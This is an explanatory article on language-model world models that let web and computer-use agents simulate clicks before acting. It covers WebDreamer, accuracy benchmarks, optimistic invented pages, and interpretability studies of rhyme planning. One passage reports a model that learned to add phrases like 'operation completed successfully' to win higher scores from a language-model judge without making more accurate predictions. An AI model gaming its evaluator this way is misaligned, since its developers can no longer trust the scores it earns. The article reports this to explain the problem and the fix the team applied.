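Many clicks change something outside the browser, for example by submitting an order, creating an account or changing privacy settings (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*). An agent that tried every button to see what happened might place several orders.

One mistake in office software can corrupt a document, even though such software looks safer because it responds predictably and has an undo button. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out this risk in *Computer-Using World Model*, and add that each action takes time and that undo works only in some situations.

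### How WebDreamer chooses a click

Gu and colleagues built a system called WebDreamer, which uses a language model both as its transition model and to produce its value estimates. In one of their examples, an agent on a shopping site goes through these steps:

1. The language model looks at a screenshot and proposes several actions. A second prompt removes the ones that are unlikely to help. Three remain: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box.
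2. For each action, the model writes a short description of what would change on the page. For "Electronics", it might describe a list of subcategories that includes data storage.
3. To look further ahead, the model imagines a next action on the described page and describes the result of that too.
4. The model scores each imagined sequence 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages the scores from several simulations. "Electronics" gets the highest average, 0.8, which could come from three scores of 1 and two of 0.5.
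5. The agent clicks "Electronics", observes the real page and starts again.

The researchers compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which picks each action without simulating anything, and with an agent that searched by actually clicking and then going back. All three used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers could run the search agent only in VisualWebArena, a set of private copies of websites, because there they could return to a previous page by resetting the copy and repeating the earlier clicks.

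| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | Mind2Web-Live (live sites) | Time per VisualWebArena task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% | 68–88 s |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 179–234 s |
| Search with real clicks | 26.2% | – | – | 749–972 s |

The live tests were small, and the gain on Mind2Web-Live was five more tasks out of 104. Current models are far more capable, so these success rates are out of date, but the comparison still shows what simulation can add to the same model.

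WebDreamer took about a quarter as long as the search with real clicks, but it probably did not simulate actions faster than real time. On average, it needed 20 to 29 seconds more per action than the reactive agent, and most pages load faster than that. It saved time by avoiding the resets and repeated clicks. It could also consider an irreversible action without taking it.

Some of the improvement might have come just from considering several actions. To test this, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the model score the proposed actions directly. On the shopping tasks, this version did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than the full system, so the written predictions affected the choices.

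WebDreamer performed best when it simulated one action ahead, and worse with two or three. In longer simulations, the model tended to generate useful next actions that were not available on the page it had just described. All the simulated sequences then looked fairly successful, which made it harder to choose between them.

### How accurate the predictions are

Later researchers trained language models to predict the next page or system state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained models on recorded interactions with text-based environments, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. They measured how often a single prediction exactly matched the real response. They also had agents complete whole tasks inside the model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The last column is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success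 rate when they worked directly in the real environment.

| Environment | Single predictions correct | Replayed success ÷ direct success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The TextWorld score probably understates the model's accuracy, because the test counted correct predictions in different words as wrong. In WebShop, if each prediction had a 79% chance of being correct and errors were independent, five predictions in a row would all be correct only 31% of the time. The agent's success rate fell less than this would suggest, presumably because many errors did not change its actions. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) warns that predictions can closely match the real text at each step and still lead to actions that fail when replayed. It proposes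 training models for consistent behaviour instead of similar wording.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop on longer tasks. Given an action and two possible next states, three language models picked the right one 77% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they had to write a plan for a whole task, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the correct procedure. In one task, an agent had to insert a picture at the cursor in a document, but its plan did not preserve the cursor's position. When the models could read relevant tutorials, 85% to 95% of their plans matched. That result partly measures copying, because the researchers had also derived the correct procedures from tutorials.

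More recent models still predict some environments poorly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, scores predictions by leading models of mid-2026 from 0 to 100 by comparing them with real responses. The best scores were 70 for calls to software tools, 68 for software engineering, 55 for web pages and only 38 for web searches. A model cannot deduce today's search results from learning how a search page works.

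### Predicting the part that differs

Most of a web page usually stays the same after a click, so a model can predict nearly all of the next page correctly and still miss the only change that matters. *DynaWeb* (2026) describes a model that first writes a description of the change it predicts, then applies that change to the current page.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a model to describe an action's result in a way that distinguishes it from the result of another action. During training, a second language model reads the description and two real pages, without being told which action the agent took. The first model earns a reward if the second picks the page that action produced.

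On new examples, this method led to the right page 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the model Gu and colleagues trained. A model trained on the same data to reproduce the whole page scored 47.8%, which is about as good as guessing and worse than its 62.9% without the extra training.

The researchers then tested the predictions in an agent that used GPT-4o. The agent completed 13.9% of tasks when it acted reactively, 21.8% when it proposed five actions and ranked them, and 28.5% when it also read a prediction for each action. The predictions therefore accounted for a little less than half of the total gain.

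Other results have been less encouraging. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recorded sessions on the open web. Using it to compare actions raised the success rate on a set of simple browser tasks from 64.3% to between 64.8% and 67.5%. The 67.5% result used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o to score the predictions, so some of the gain may have come from better scoring.

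The same model was more useful for training agents. After training on 8,000 simulated sessions, a small agent completed 20.7% of tasks on a harder test, up from 9.8%. Like the agents that practised inside a model of Doom or Minecraft, this agent did not have to run the simulation when it acted.

### Plausible pages that do not exist

A language model learns what pages generally look like, so its mistakes tend to look realistic. Xiao and colleagues had their largest model describe changes to a page in ordinary language. Another language model judged its description more realistic than the real one 54% of the time, but the largest model scored only 38.5 out of 100 on a separate measure of accuracy.

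The invented results also tend to be too favourable to the agent's action, as Xiao and colleagues report for their model. The Qwen Team found a related problem while training its model with scores from a language-model judge. The model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The team reduced this by checking some predictions with program code and requiring exact matches where only one answer could be correct.

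Optimistic predictions are particularly harmful when an agent uses them to decide whether to commit to an action. Suppose an agent has filled 100 shopping baskets, 30 of which contain the right item. Its model predicts success for 27 of the 30 right baskets and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. If the agent buys only when the model predicts success, 27 of its 41 purchases are right, or 66%. If a more optimistic model predicts success for the same 27 right baskets but 42 of the wrong ones, the agent still avoids 28 wrong purchases, but only 27 of its 69 purchases are right, or 39%.

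Li and colleagues tested this use of simulation in WebShop, where checking out ends the task. Before each checkout, the agent simulated the result and continued shopping if the model predicted failure. The table shows success rates by the maximum number of checks allowed.

| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
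| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Checking helped every agent, but the stronger ones gained only a few points, and all three did worse with 50 checks than with 4. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's input and lead it to behave in unfamiliar ways, which the model predicts less reliably.

### Comparing the prediction with the real page

After each action, the agent can compare the page it predicted with the page it sees. This stops an invented page from becoming the starting point for the next prediction. Li and colleagues found that starting GPT-4o's simulated shopping sessions with real search results raised the ratio of replayed to direct success from 56% to nearly 100%.

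But the agent can compare its prediction with the result only after it clicks. Suppose it predicts that "Buy now" will open a page where it can review the order, but the button places the order immediately. The agent will notice the error when the confirmation appears and can avoid repeating it, but by then it has spent the money. The comparison also tests only the prediction for the action the agent took. If the model wrongly predicts that a link is useless, the agent will not follow it and may never discover the mistake.

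Comparing pages therefore repairs errors well only when the agent can go back. Before an action it cannot undo, an agent can reduce the risk of error by using harmless actions to collect facts. For example, it can run the search, open the product page and read the returns policy, so that it only has to simulate the effect of the final click. Tutorials can help it predict that effect, as they did in the tests by Mei and colleagues.

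Even perfect predictions do not guarantee better choices. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine AI models try actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. The tasks included grid games, navigating a home and moving objects with a robot arm. Average success fell for six of the models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

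The copy made no prediction errors, so the problem was how the agents used it. Some simulated repeatedly without making progress, and others misread the results. In a related test, agents answered questions about pictures using a video model as the simulator, and they often used it to confirm a first guess. If the guess was wrong, a vague request could produce a scene that seemed to support it. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing them. WebDreamer's program does this automatically, which may be one reason its predictions helped even though they were less accurate.

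### Look-ahead inside the network

WebDreamer's simulations are written text, so researchers can read them, and can edit or remove them to see whether the agent's choices change. A language model might also look ahead internally, without writing anything down. The Qwen Team suggests that training can encourage this. After one of its models was trained to predict the results of actions, it completed 39.6% of a set of command-line tasks, up from 33.3%, with no further training in acting. The model may have learned to simulate results internally, or it may just have learned more about how the commands work.

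Poetry provides more direct evidence. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes two ways the model could produce a rhyme. It could improvise, choosing the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the word beforehand and write the line to lead up to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", appeared before the model began the second line. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", the model wrote a different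 line that led naturally to "green". The early activity therefore influenced both the rhyme and the words before it.

Researchers have found similar effects in some other models. In *What's the plan?* (2026), changing a model's activity to favour a different answer that began with a consonant made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often before that answer. This happened in all 23 models tested, though it requires looking only one word ahead.

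The evidence in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) is harder to interpret. It reports that a simple program could predict the coming rhyme much better from a model's activity at the end of the first line than from its activity partway through the second. But the end of the first line determines which words will rhyme, so some of that activity may represent the sound to match rather than a chosen word.

Some models seem to find their rhymes late in the line. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the models it examined begin the second line with little planning. Near the end, they retrieve the sound of the first line's last word and use it to find a rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* found no plan at the line break in openly available models, although Lindsey and colleagues had found one there in earlier work. When the researchers inserted a word's activity while the model wrote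 the line, the word appeared in 1,545 lines, but it was the first word in 1,540 of them. The insertion changed the next word but never the rhyme. Whether a model plans its rhymes early therefore seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on the method used to detect planning.

Even clear evidence that a model chooses a rhyme early would not show that it compares the outcomes of actions. A model can choose "rabbit" because it rhymes and suits a line about a carrot, without predicting how a line ending in "habit" would turn out. The chosen word is a target, much like the goal direction in a rat's theta sweeps. The model also writes every word between the line break and the rhyme, so it can carry out the plan itself. An agent that clicks "Buy now", however, has to predict how a website will respond, and that prediction may be wrong.

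Researchers could look for hidden simulation of that kind by giving an agent a choice between two buttons and checking for internal activity that represents each button's result before it clicks. They could then alter that activity to change the predicted result of one button, while keeping the instructions and the page the same. If the agent switched buttons only when the change made the other button's predicted result the better one for its task, that would be good evidence that it had compared the two outcomes.
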